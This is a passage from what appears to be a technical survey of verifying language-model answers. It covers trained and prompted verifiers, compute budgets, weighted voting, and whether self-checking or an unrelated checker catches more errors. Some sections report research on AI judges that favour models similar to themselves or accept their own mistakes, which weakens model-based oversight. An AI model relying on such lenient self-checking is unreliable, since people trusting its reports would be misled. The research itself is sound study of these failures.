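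The gains from untrained verifiers are less certain than they appear in the table. The tests used 128 problems from MATH, 64 from GPQA-Diamond and 30 from AIME, so the gain on each of these three benchmarks amounts to about two problems or fewer.

Problem difficulty affected the size of the trained Llama verifier's gain over the vote more than the computation it needed to match the vote. On the hardest level of MATH, the verifier beat the vote by up to a relative 30%, much more than on the easiest level. On AIME 2024, which is harder still, it nearly doubled the vote's accuracy. But it needed 16 times the computation to match the vote on AIME, compared with eight times on MATH, so checking did not become worthwhile with less computation on harder problems.

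Singhi and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a compute budget C between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks of each.

The system used best-of-N, which put the verifier at a disadvantage because combining verifier scores with votes often does better. Combining them might have lowered the compute budgets at which verification matched drawing more samples.

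### Adding cheap scores to a vote

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* tested that combination with its 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The researchers collected one response from each of ten models to a large set of mathematics problems. They trained the verifier to score correct responses above incorrect ones, using about 11,400 problems that had both correct and incorrect responses. The verifier reads only the final write-up of a solution, not the long reasoning before it, so it needs little compute. Including the reasoning also made its selections worse.

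The study combined scores and votes in two ways. One was the plain weighted vote. The other, pessimistic verification, averages the scores behind each answer and subtracts a penalty for answers that few solutions reached:

value of an answer = average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of solutions that reached the answer, and α, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls the size of the penalty. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions agree on an answer and have an average score of 0.6, while a lone solution with a different answer scores 0.95. Subtracting the penalties of 0.08 and 0.87 leaves 0.52 for the common answer and 0.08 for the other. The method therefore selects the common answer, whereas best-of-N would have returned the lone solution.

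| Selection among 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The verifier alone did worse than the vote on all three mathematics sets, but adding it to the vote improved accuracy on every set for about 2% more computation. The verifier has about a twentieth as many parameters as the generator and is a much weaker solver, so its own problem-solving ability is unlikely to explain the gain. The consistency of the gain across four sets is more persuasive than the lead on any one of them. The 2.5-point lead on AIME 2025, for example, is less than one problem out of 30, and the study's narrow error margins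 reflect repeated draws of solutions to the same problems, not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

The researchers then compared these combinations with Heimdall on AIME 2025 at equal computation. Heimdall also used pessimistic verification, so both methods took votes into account. The combinations led by 6.1 points with enough computation for about eight unchecked solutions, and by 2.5 points with enough for 16. When Heimdall checked each solution twice, its best setting, it took the lead at 2.2 × 10^16 operations. That is enough computation for about 35 solutions with the combinations, or eight or nine checked twice by Heimdall. With one check per solution, Heimdall stayed behind even with 128 solutions.

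The faster method's headline lead of 15.3 points comes from a comparison by time, at a budget of 13.8 minutes. According to the study's measurements, that is enough time to write one solution and have Heimdall check it twice, so Heimdall had no alternatives to choose between, while the faster method had time for 16 solutions. At 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to check four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points. Heimdall overtook the faster method at about 22.5 minutes.

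### What training the verifier adds

Researchers isolate the effect of training by comparing a trained generative verifier with the same base model prompted to check solutions. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, Singhi and colleagues found that the trained verifier needed up to 16 times less computation to match the prompted model's accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote the checks used to train the verifier and had access to the correct solutions, so some of that gain may be knowledge passed on from a stronger model.

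Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used much less training data. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, writes a long check that judges every step of a solution. To make the training data, they had a 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept only the checks that agreed with the human label on every step. About a fifth of the checks passed this filter and had a usable format. The training set had 1,000 checks covering about 8,000 step labels.

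The next table shows how well each model judged whether solutions in the OmniMath part of ProcessBench contained a mistake. The scores are F1 for whole solutions, so they are not comparable with the earlier ProcessBench scores for locating errors. Random guessing scores 32.7.

| Base model | F1 untrained | F1 trained | No usable verdict, untrained | No usable verdict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
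| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.4 | 75.7 | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.7 | 74.0 | 20.9% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 85.7 | 18.6% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.5 | 73.2 | 10.9% | 7.9% |

Part of this improvement comes from fixing failures that have little to do with recognizing mistakes. The untrained models often got stuck in loops, ran out of tokens, or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. Before training, the smallest model scored far below random guessing and gave no usable verdict more than half the time, so much of its 70-point gain must come from learning to finish and answer in the right format.

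A better prompt could also have replaced some of the training. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained 14-billion-parameter model to find the first wrong step before giving its verdict, its score rose from 67.8 to 76.6. That 8.8-point rise is about half of the 17.9 points gained from training, so the remaining 9.1 points are a fairer estimate of what training added for this model. Some of those 9.1 points may still reflect better formatting, because 17.9% of outputs had no usable verdict even with the better prompt. The rest probably did not come from copying a stronger verifier, since the model that wrote the training checks scored only 55.5 as a judge.

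At the same token budget, ThinkPRM, the trained verifier, beat the untrained judge by 7.2% on 200 OmniMath problems. Both models rechecked their work for up to four rounds. ThinkPRM made better use of the extra tokens, while the judge got worse after about 16,000. The judge had the weaker prompt, so this comparison probably also overstates the effect of training.

These scores measure only verification, so the team also tested answer accuracy by comparing ThinkPRM with majority voting at matched compute on 100 MATH-500 problems and 86 physics questions. The two were about equally accurate at small budgets, and ThinkPRM was clearly more accurate at larger ones. The team used ThinkPRM's scores here to weight a vote instead of to pick a single solution, which may be why it matched majority voting at small budgets when the verifiers in *When To Solve, When To Verify* did worse.

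*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier run code. The system checks each solution in two passes, one working forward from the problem and one working backward from the answer, and averages the two scores. In each pass, the verifier plans its checks, carries them out with up to three calls to Python, and gives a verdict. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 15,000 examples of successful checking, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples, rewarding correct verdicts.

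All versions chose among the same 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Verifier | MATH-500 | Gaokao 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to check in one pass | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| Two-pass system without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| Two-pass system with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Running code accounts for 1.6 of the 6.6 points gained on MATH-500 and 2.3 of the 5.5 gained on Gaokao 2023, a set of Chinese college-entrance problems. The rest comes from the two-pass procedure and the training. The procedure alone, with no training, beat the one-pass prompt by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao, which would leave at least 2.9 of the 5.5 points for training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each improved on the untrained result.

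This division is uncertain because *AgentV-RL* is inconsistent. Its table of results for different model sizes is described as using no training, yet the 4-billion-parameter model has exactly the same scores there as the fully trained system. If that description were right, training would have added nothing. A labeling mistake seems more likely, since the paper separately reports that each training stage helped.

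The experiment also does not control for compute. The full system used an average of 8,349 tokens to check a solution, compared with 2,560 for the one-pass prompt. The one-pass prompt could therefore have averaged three verdicts using a similar number of tokens. The results also don't include a majority vote. The generator's solutions were at most 4,096 tokens long, so checking a solution took more compute than generating one, even allowing for the verifier's smaller size. With the compute used to generate and check 128 solutions, a majority vote could have used over 250 solutions.

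The paper's headline result is that the new system leads an outcome reward model, which scored 53.8%, by 25.2 points on MATH-500. The strongest process reward model in the same comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 70.2% on MATH-500 and beat the new system on GSM8K, 95.4% to 93.3%.

### Using a cheap score to decide what to check

In some systems the final check is reliable but expensive, such as running a program against a large test suite. A reward model can save money by choosing which candidates to check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems that keep searching until a candidate passes, with the aim of reaching a correct answer at the lowest total cost.

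Let c be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate, C the cost of one check, and h the chance that a candidate with a given score would pass. If the system knew h for every score, the cheapest policy would be to check a candidate only when h is above a threshold τ, which satisfies

C × average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ × c

The expected total compute is then C/τ. Suppose c is 1 and C is 10, and a fifth of candidates get a high score and pass half the time, while the others pass 2% of the time. The equation becomes 10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ is one third. The system should check only the high-scoring candidates, which takes an expected 30 units of compute. Checking every candidate would take 11 units per attempt and succeed 11.6% of the time, for an expected total of about 95 units.

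In practice, these chances are unknown and vary from problem to problem. The team's algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds that use increasing amounts of compute. In each round it draws more candidates, ranks all the unchecked ones by score and checks those at the top. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected compute is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge. That factor is too large to usefully predict how much compute ADAP will need, but it holds for easy and hard problems alike. The team also proves that no such guarantee is possible without some assumption about how scores relate to success.

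ADAP did far better than that bound in tests on 27 competition mathematics problems and 83 programming problems, where checking a candidate took ten times as much compute as generating one. The tests compared ADAP with a fixed plan that used the same number of candidates and checks for every problem.

| Policy | Cost, mathematics | Cost, programming | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan for each trial, chosen with hindsight | 602 | 180 | 100% |
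| ADAP | 1,819 | 748 | 100% |
| Cheapest fixed plan that solves every problem | 4,597 | 3,788 | 100% |
| Best fixed plan at ADAP's cost | 1,816 | 746 | 74.4% and 88.0% |

All four policies rank candidates with the same reward model, so the savings over the fixed plans come from adjusting effort to each problem. They do not show how much the reward model contributes. Running ADAP with randomly ordered candidates would measure that.

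The tests also excluded problems for which no generated sample was correct, including 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. On a problem the generator cannot solve, ADAP would keep searching until something else stopped it. The programming results are closer to real use than the mathematics results, because a developer may well have a test suite, whereas the mathematics check relied on the published answers.

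## Checking by the generator itself, by a relative and by an unrelated model

Many of the verifiers described so far are closely related to their generators. The 2021 verifier started from its generator's weights, and in several later experiments the same model wrote and checked the solutions. An unrelated model seems safer, because a checker that shares the generator's misconceptions will probably accept the mistakes they cause.

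The studies that compare self-checking with checking by a related or unrelated model use general-purpose models prompted to act as checkers. They therefore test whether using a checker separate from the generator helps, but not whether training a checker for verification helps.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

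Using models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, where the team estimates that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors 13.5 points more often than two average models. Wrong answer keys may explain part of this, since they probably account for a growing share of the questions that the best models miss.

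A verifier often works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is checking, so it can miss errors it shares with the generator. Kim and colleagues simulated this by grading models against one model's answers instead of the answer key. Each model used as the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

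Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect with judges that read free-text answers. They measured the similarity of two models as their agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time then agree on 82% of questions. An observed agreement of 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%, so it gives a similarity of 0.5. The team's version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and also accounts for the models' confidence.

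Nine judges graded 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

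Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, and the best single judge did better than the panel. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a common formula for the effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

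*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether the results of long tasks met written requirements. Their average scores were similar, but their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some errors came from differences in strictness, such as GPT-5.4 treating optional conditions as required. However, a low overlap doesn't establish that the judges err independently. If two judges each err independently on a quarter of the cases, they share only 14% of all the errors that either one makes.

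### Verifier gain within and between families

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of checkers, with 37 models and nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. The main results come from 21 post-trained models in four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model both solved problems and judged solutions.

Their measure is verifier gain, introduced earlier as precision minus the generator's accuracy. If the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then

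verifier gain = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f] − p

To see whether verifier gain predicts results when attempts are limited, the team resampled with all 144 pairings of 12 of the smaller models. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. A single round of checking is therefore enough to compare pairs without resampling.

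On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers. They tended to accept more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written, but slightly fewer of those written by models in other families.

Grouping the models by family label probably understates how much a verifier's separate origin helps, because some of the pairs counted as unrelated share their pretraining. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model.

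Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly, by converting solutions into numerical vectors and comparing the vectors for each pair of models. Among the 108 pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and verifier gain was lower when the generator's solutions were more similar to the verifier's own. Among the 24 pairs from the same family, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. The pattern was the same when similarity was measured by the probability each verifier assigned to the generator's text.

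These averages are weaker evidence for independence than they look, because verifier gain also depends on how strong both models are. When a model checks itself, the generator and verifier are equally strong, while the averages for other pairings include strong verifiers checking weak generators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model solves 90% of problems and a weak one solves 40%. As a verifier, the strong model accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while the weak model accepts 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. These rates are the same whichever model wrote the answer.

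| Pairing | Generator's accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model checks itself | 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 |
| Weak model checks itself | 40% | 43.8% | 3.8 |
| Strong model checks the weak one | 40% | 85.7% | 45.7 |
| Weak model checks the strong one | 90% | 91.3% | 1.3 |

In the example, the average gain is 6.3 points for self-checking and 23.5 for checking the other model, even though independence plays no part. This problem affects the comparison between relatives and unrelated models less, because every family includes models of different sizes. It still has some effect, because the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models are strong as a group, so relatives that check them have less to improve.

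The rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers doesn't depend on the generator's accuracy in this mechanical way, but the generator's strength still affects it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 12 benchmarks, and found that strong generators' errors are harder to detect than weak ones'. The better solvers in the larger study may therefore have accepted more of their own errors because those errors were harder for any verifier to detect, rather than because they favored their own work.

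Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor results of self-checking, that reasoning models already check themselves while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that gained somewhat from self-checking. The link is plausible, but it rests on four families, and the two that check themselves most while solving are also the strongest.

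Agents can also check their work often and still miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten software agents, working through a command line, tried to verify their finished work in 99.5% of cases. When a check flagged an error, it was right 92.7% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. A further check may therefore add little even when many errors remain, because the model misses the same ones again.

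Checking brought larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in tests of factual knowledge. A filled-in Sudoku grid is easy to check against the rules, while checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it. If a model lacks that knowledge, only a source with different knowledge can help.

### Replacing one vote in seven

In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) compared a different model with another sample from the generator. The first result strongly favored the different model, but follow-up tests changed the interpretation of that result.

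For each problem, the generator gives seven answers, and Shu uses the answer key to mark each one right or wrong. The group counts as right if most of its answers are marked right. Shu then replaces one of the seven marks with a mark for the second model and averages the results over all seven possible replacements. The second model's mark appears to come from its own answer to the problem, so the experiment is closer to adding another solver's vote than to having a model check a solution. A deployed system could not vote this way because it would not have the answer key.

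Replacing one of the seven marks can change the majority only when three or four of them are right. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini answered 190 hard MATH-500 problems in three separate runs, and 59 of the 570 votes were that close. On those 59, substituting a mark from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy by 24.2 points, while substituting one from an eighth GPT-4o mini answer changed it by 0.0 points.

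The effect follows exactly from two counts. With three right marks, the replacement helps if it removes one of the four wrong marks and the new one is right. With four right marks, it does harm if it removes one of the four right marks and the new one is wrong. Either removal has probability 4/7, so

effect = (4/7) × (A − B) / n

where n is the number of decisive cases, A is the number of 3–4 votes on which the new mark is right, and B is the number of 4–3 votes on which it is wrong. The counts below follow from the accuracies that Shu reports.

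| Generator and source of the new mark | Lead in accuracy over the generator | Decisive cases | A | B | Effect on decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (mathematics) | +22.0 | 59 | 31 of 33 | 6 of 26 | +24.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, another draw | +1.3 | 59 | 12 of 33 | 12 of 26 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o mini (mathematics) | −20.9 | 51 | 6 of 13 | 16 of 38 | −11.2 |
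| Kimi-K2.7-Code, GPT-4.1 mini (programming) | −0.8 | 14 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 11 | −24.5 |
| Doubao 1.5 Lite, GPT-5.4 (programming) | +30.5 | 36 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 24 | +17.5 |

When Shu swapped the roles of the two mathematics models, using a different model made results worse. The models were as unrelated as before, but the second model, GPT-4o mini, was now weaker than the generator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Shu chose the last pair in the table to test a much stronger second model, and the benefit returned. Shu concludes that the usual comparison between a different model and another draw from the generator mixes up origin and strength, because another draw always has the generator's accuracy, while a different model may be stronger or weaker.

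The counts are small. The 14 decisive cases in the first programming experiment come from only nine tasks. The extra draw's effect is exactly zero because two counts of 12 happened to cancel, and its 95% interval extends about nine points either way. The effects are also modest when measured over all the votes. The 24.2-point gain on decisive cases amounts to 2.5 points on the full mathematics set, and the 11.2-point loss amounts to 1.5 points.

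Independence still had some effect. The generator is unreliable on close votes, so another draw from it was right on only 44% of the decisive cases, compared with 65% overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was still right on 86% of them. To remove its accuracy advantage, Shu randomly changed some of its correct marks to incorrect ones until its overall accuracy matched the generator's. It still added 11.5 points, because the random errors were not concentrated on the problems that were hard for GPT-4o mini.

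This does not happen in every setting. By the formula above, doing the same to GPT-5.4 in the programming experiment would leave an effect close to zero, because most of the close votes there already had a correct majority, so a wrong mark had more chances to do harm. Real errors also cluster, unlike random ones. GPT-4.1 mini's overall accuracy was 87%, almost the same as its generator's, but its accuracy on the decisive cases was only 36%.

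The harm from a weaker model mostly disappears under ordinary majority voting. Shu repeated the mathematics analysis, replacing one of the seven answers with the second model's answer and counting votes as usual. In the 158 votes close enough for this to matter, the stronger model added 15.0 points and another draw added 4.5. With the roles exchanged, the weaker model's effect was −0.9 points, indistinguishable from zero. A weak model's wrong answer usually differs from the other wrong answers, so it rarely adds to a competing answer's votes, whereas marking the right answer "wrong" always counts against it.

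Shu also could not get a stronger signal from the generator by sampling more answers. A majority vote over 17 other GPT-4o mini answers was right 63.9% of the time, no better than a single answer at 64.1%. If the answers' errors had been independent, the vote would have been far more accurate.

### The same samples with a different checker

Agrawal and colleagues changed only the checking model and kept the samples, prompt and decision rule fixed. The generators were three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each gave four answers per problem, and if all four agreed, the system returned that answer immediately.

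When the solutions gave different answers, the checker read one solution for each answer, without seeing how many votes each answer had. It had to quote the facts from the problem that each solution used and mark whether the solution used them correctly. It then had to do the same for the conditions the method required and label the solution sound or flawed. The system returned the answer whose solution passed every check. If several passed, it returned the one with the most votes, and if none did, it kept the majority answer.

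In one condition the generator checked its own solutions this way, and in the other gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, checked them. JEEBench, the third benchmark here, consists of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over four samples | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Generator checks its own solutions | 85.1% (−3.3) | 54.1% (−2.3) | 21.8% (−2.2) |
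| gpt-oss-120b checks, same prompt | 93.5% (+5.0) | 62.3% (+5.9) | 27.5% (+3.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b judges freely | 94.1% (+5.6) | 66.0% (+9.6) | 36.7% (+12.7) |
| Coverage | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The difference between the two checkers is too large and too consistent to be chance. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b corrected 61 wrong majority answers and spoiled 2 right ones, while the generators corrected 18 of their own and spoiled 57. (The generators' loss on JEEBench, taken alone, could be chance, with p = 0.08.)

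The transcripts suggest that a generator tends to repeat its misreading when it checks its own solution. In one problem, Sara earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The generator quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. The researchers had altered the wording of some problems so that the obvious method failed. In 83% of 41 self-checks on disputed problems of this kind, the generator discussed the changed condition and still approved the solution that misused it.

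### When a verdict should overturn a vote

Agrawal and colleagues also derived how strong a verdict must be before it should overrule the majority. The votes are evidence too. On a development set from GSM8K, an answer with one of the four votes was right 9.7% of the time, an answer with two votes 51.1%, and an answer with three votes 77.8%. If p(v) is the chance that an answer with v votes is right, its odds are

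ρ(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(v))

which gives 0.11, 1.05 and 3.5 for one, two and three votes.

The strength of a "sound" verdict is its likelihood ratio Λ, the share of right answers that the checker calls sound divided by the share of wrong answers that it calls sound. This is t/f in the notation used for verifier gain. By Bayes' rule, a "sound" verdict multiplies an answer's odds by Λ. An answer with c votes should therefore replace a majority answer with m votes only if Λρ(c) is greater than ρ(m), or

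Λ > ρ(m) / ρ(c)

The threshold is 32.4 for a 3–1 split and 9.7 for a 2–1–1 split. For a tie it is 1, so any informative verdict is worth using.

On GSM8K, the generators accepted 57.0% of right answers and 36.5% of wrong ones as sound, a ratio of 1.6. gpt-oss-120b accepted 86.7% of right answers and only 1.8% of wrong ones, a ratio of 47.5. An answer with one vote has a 10% chance of being right. Acceptance by the generator raises that chance to about 15%, far below the majority answer's 78%, while acceptance by gpt-oss-120b raises it to about 84%.

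Adding the generator's "flawed" verdict on the majority answer helps little. Even assuming the two verdicts are independent, which overstates their value, the combined ratio would be 2.3.

The threshold of 32.4 applied to few of the decisions that produced the gain. When the team recalculated the thresholds from the full GSM8K results, 52 of gpt-oss-120b's 66 changes to the majority answer were on closer splits, where the threshold was between 0.2 and 6.3. For 3–1 splits, the new threshold was 51.9, slightly above the checker's 47.5. The checker overturned 14 of those majorities, which corrected 10 answers and made 2 correct answers wrong. This was better than the rule would predict, though based on very few cases.

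The derivation also shows that self-checking need not have lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell by two to three points because the system acted on every "sound" verdict, even though the generators' verdicts carried almost no information. A system that applied the threshold would have used those verdicts only to break ties, and would have lost little or no accuracy.

Some of the loss may also come from the structured format, which performed poorly even with the better checker. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned about the candidates and named the best one, it beat its structured checks on all three benchmarks, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, and used fewer tokens. In the structured format, the share of right answers it passed fell as the problems got harder, from 86.7% on GSM8K to 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on JEEBench, so the system repeatedly fell back on the vote. Loosening the decision rule did not help.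 The team could not explain the drop and reports the format as a negative result.

No condition let the generators judge freely in the same way. The closest one asked each generator to name the most consistent of its own four samples, which changed accuracy by +0.9, +0.4 and −1.9 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, so self-selection under a looser prompt appears neither to help nor to harm accuracy.

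Of the two missing controls mentioned earlier, the lack of extra samples at matched compute is less worrying than the lack of a test of the checker answering alone. gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token, so its tokens take about as much computation as the generators' do. Judging freely added 21%, 49% and 69% to the tokens used on the three benchmarks, or the equivalent of roughly one, two and three more samples. The fourth sample had added so little to the vote that a few more would probably not have matched gains of 5.6 to 12.7 points.

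The checker's own accuracy could change the interpretation much more. On the original problems, which were included whether or not gpt-oss-120b could solve them, judging freely still gained 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points over the vote. But the checker's picks were right on only 67.4% of the original MATH-500 problems, and such a reasoning model can probably solve many more on its own.

### Separating strength from independence

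In both studies, every clear gain came from a checker that was also the stronger solver. To isolate the effect of independence, researchers need to compare how a model treats its own errors with how it treats equally difficult errors from other models.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own errors, using medical questions about images. Six small models answered the questions, and each then judged all six models' wrong answers, using the same prompt and without being told which model wrote them. A statistical model adjusted for some verifiers being more lenient than others and for some generators' errors being more convincing to all verifiers. After both adjustments, all six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. At those ratios,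 a verifier that accepts a certain kind of error from another model half the time would accept the same kind from itself about 70% to 90% of the time.

A model has the most trouble rejecting its own mistakes because they are usually answers it finds plausible. Recognizing its own writing is probably not the main reason. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model's ability to detect a wrong answer depended on how plausible the model found it, even when the answer came from another source. The model abandoned 75% of the hard wrong answers, 93% of the easy ones and 99% of the unrelated ones.

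The verifiers in the medical study were wrong about half the time overall and accepted 71.0% of wrong answers, so the effect may be smaller in tasks that models can check well. The comparison also covers only wrong answers, and a verifier that rejects more of those may reject more right ones too.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, were more skeptical that judges choosing between two answers favor their own. Earlier studies had found that models often prefer their own inferior answer to a better one. The team replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from another model and asked the judge to choose again. Judges preferred the replacement almost as often, which accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. Most of the bias came from judges being unreliable on questions they could not answer well themselves.

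Some bias remained after the correction, particularly in larger models. On one set of general instructions, three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed none, while the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions still favored their own inferior answers by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also reports that harmful self-preference occurred mainly where the judge was bad at the task, and that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

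The two sets of results differ partly because the tasks differ. When a judge compares its own answer with a better one, the comparison may reveal the flaw in its own, whereas a verifier that accepts or rejects a single answer has nothing to compare it with. Self-checking may therefore be riskier in resampling, where each answer is checked separately, than in choosing from a pool.

In reviews of longer documents, the effects are hard to separate. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The mixed pair's advantage may not come from diversity, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well. On the 29 documents with complete data,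 they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance.

The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. The descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, and the program that matched findings to errors relied partly on shared words. In the run used for this comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean.

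A checker can be the same model as the generator and still be independent in what it examines. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages a model can have when checking its own work: it can compare conflicting attempts, focus on one claim at a time, look up a source or redo a calculation. This fits the earlier tree-search experiments, in which seeing a program's output improved a discriminator more than fine-tuning did. Training can help too. The successful selector in the Countdown experiment was a trained copy of the generator, so a useful verifier does not have to start from a different model.

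There is fairly good evidence that models are especially likely to accept their own errors, although the best-controlled test covers only one domain and small models. No comparably controlled test shows that an unrelated checker is better than an equally strong relative. Accurate models have been found to share many errors, which is a reason to expect a modest difference. A checker's strength has a larger demonstrated effect than its origin, but none of these experiments separates a strong checker's skill at judging from its ability to solve the problem. Agrawal and colleagues plan to vary the checker's size within one model family, which would measure the effect of strength while keeping origin roughly constant.

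## Does the second model select an answer or solve the problem?

A second model can improve a system's answers either by recognizing the right candidate or by solving the problem itself and returning its own answer, whatever the candidates contain. Agrawal and colleagues changed only the checker and found that a stronger one turned a loss into a gain, but either ability could explain that result. *Selecting or Solving?*, published in November 2026, measures the two abilities separately for questions about long videos.

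The main generator, Qwen3.5-27B, receives frames sampled from a video and writes eight answers, with reasoning, to a multiple-choice question. A verifier then receives frames from the same video and the candidate answers, and picks an option. The researchers used five benchmarks and verifiers that ranged from Phi-3.5-Vision, a small and fairly weak open model, to the 8- and 38-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All the verifiers are general-purpose models prompted to choose an option, not models trained to score answers.

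### Two controls

A verifier asked to choose among candidates can still return an answer that none of them proposed. If all eight candidates answer B or C and the verifier answers D, it has not selected any of their answers. Ordinary scoring counts D as a success if it is right, while candidates-only scoring counts it as wrong either way.

On TempCompass, a benchmark about how events unfold over time, Muse gave an answer that was not in the candidate pool on 4.7% of questions, and candidates-only scoring lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points. About four fifths of those answers were therefore correct, which shows that Muse was solving those questions.

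Candidates-only scoring misses cases where the verifier works out answer D itself and then picks it from the candidates. To detect this, The Selection Increment subtracts the verifier's accuracy without the candidates from its accuracy when choosing among them.

The verifier's lead over a majority vote then splits into two parts:

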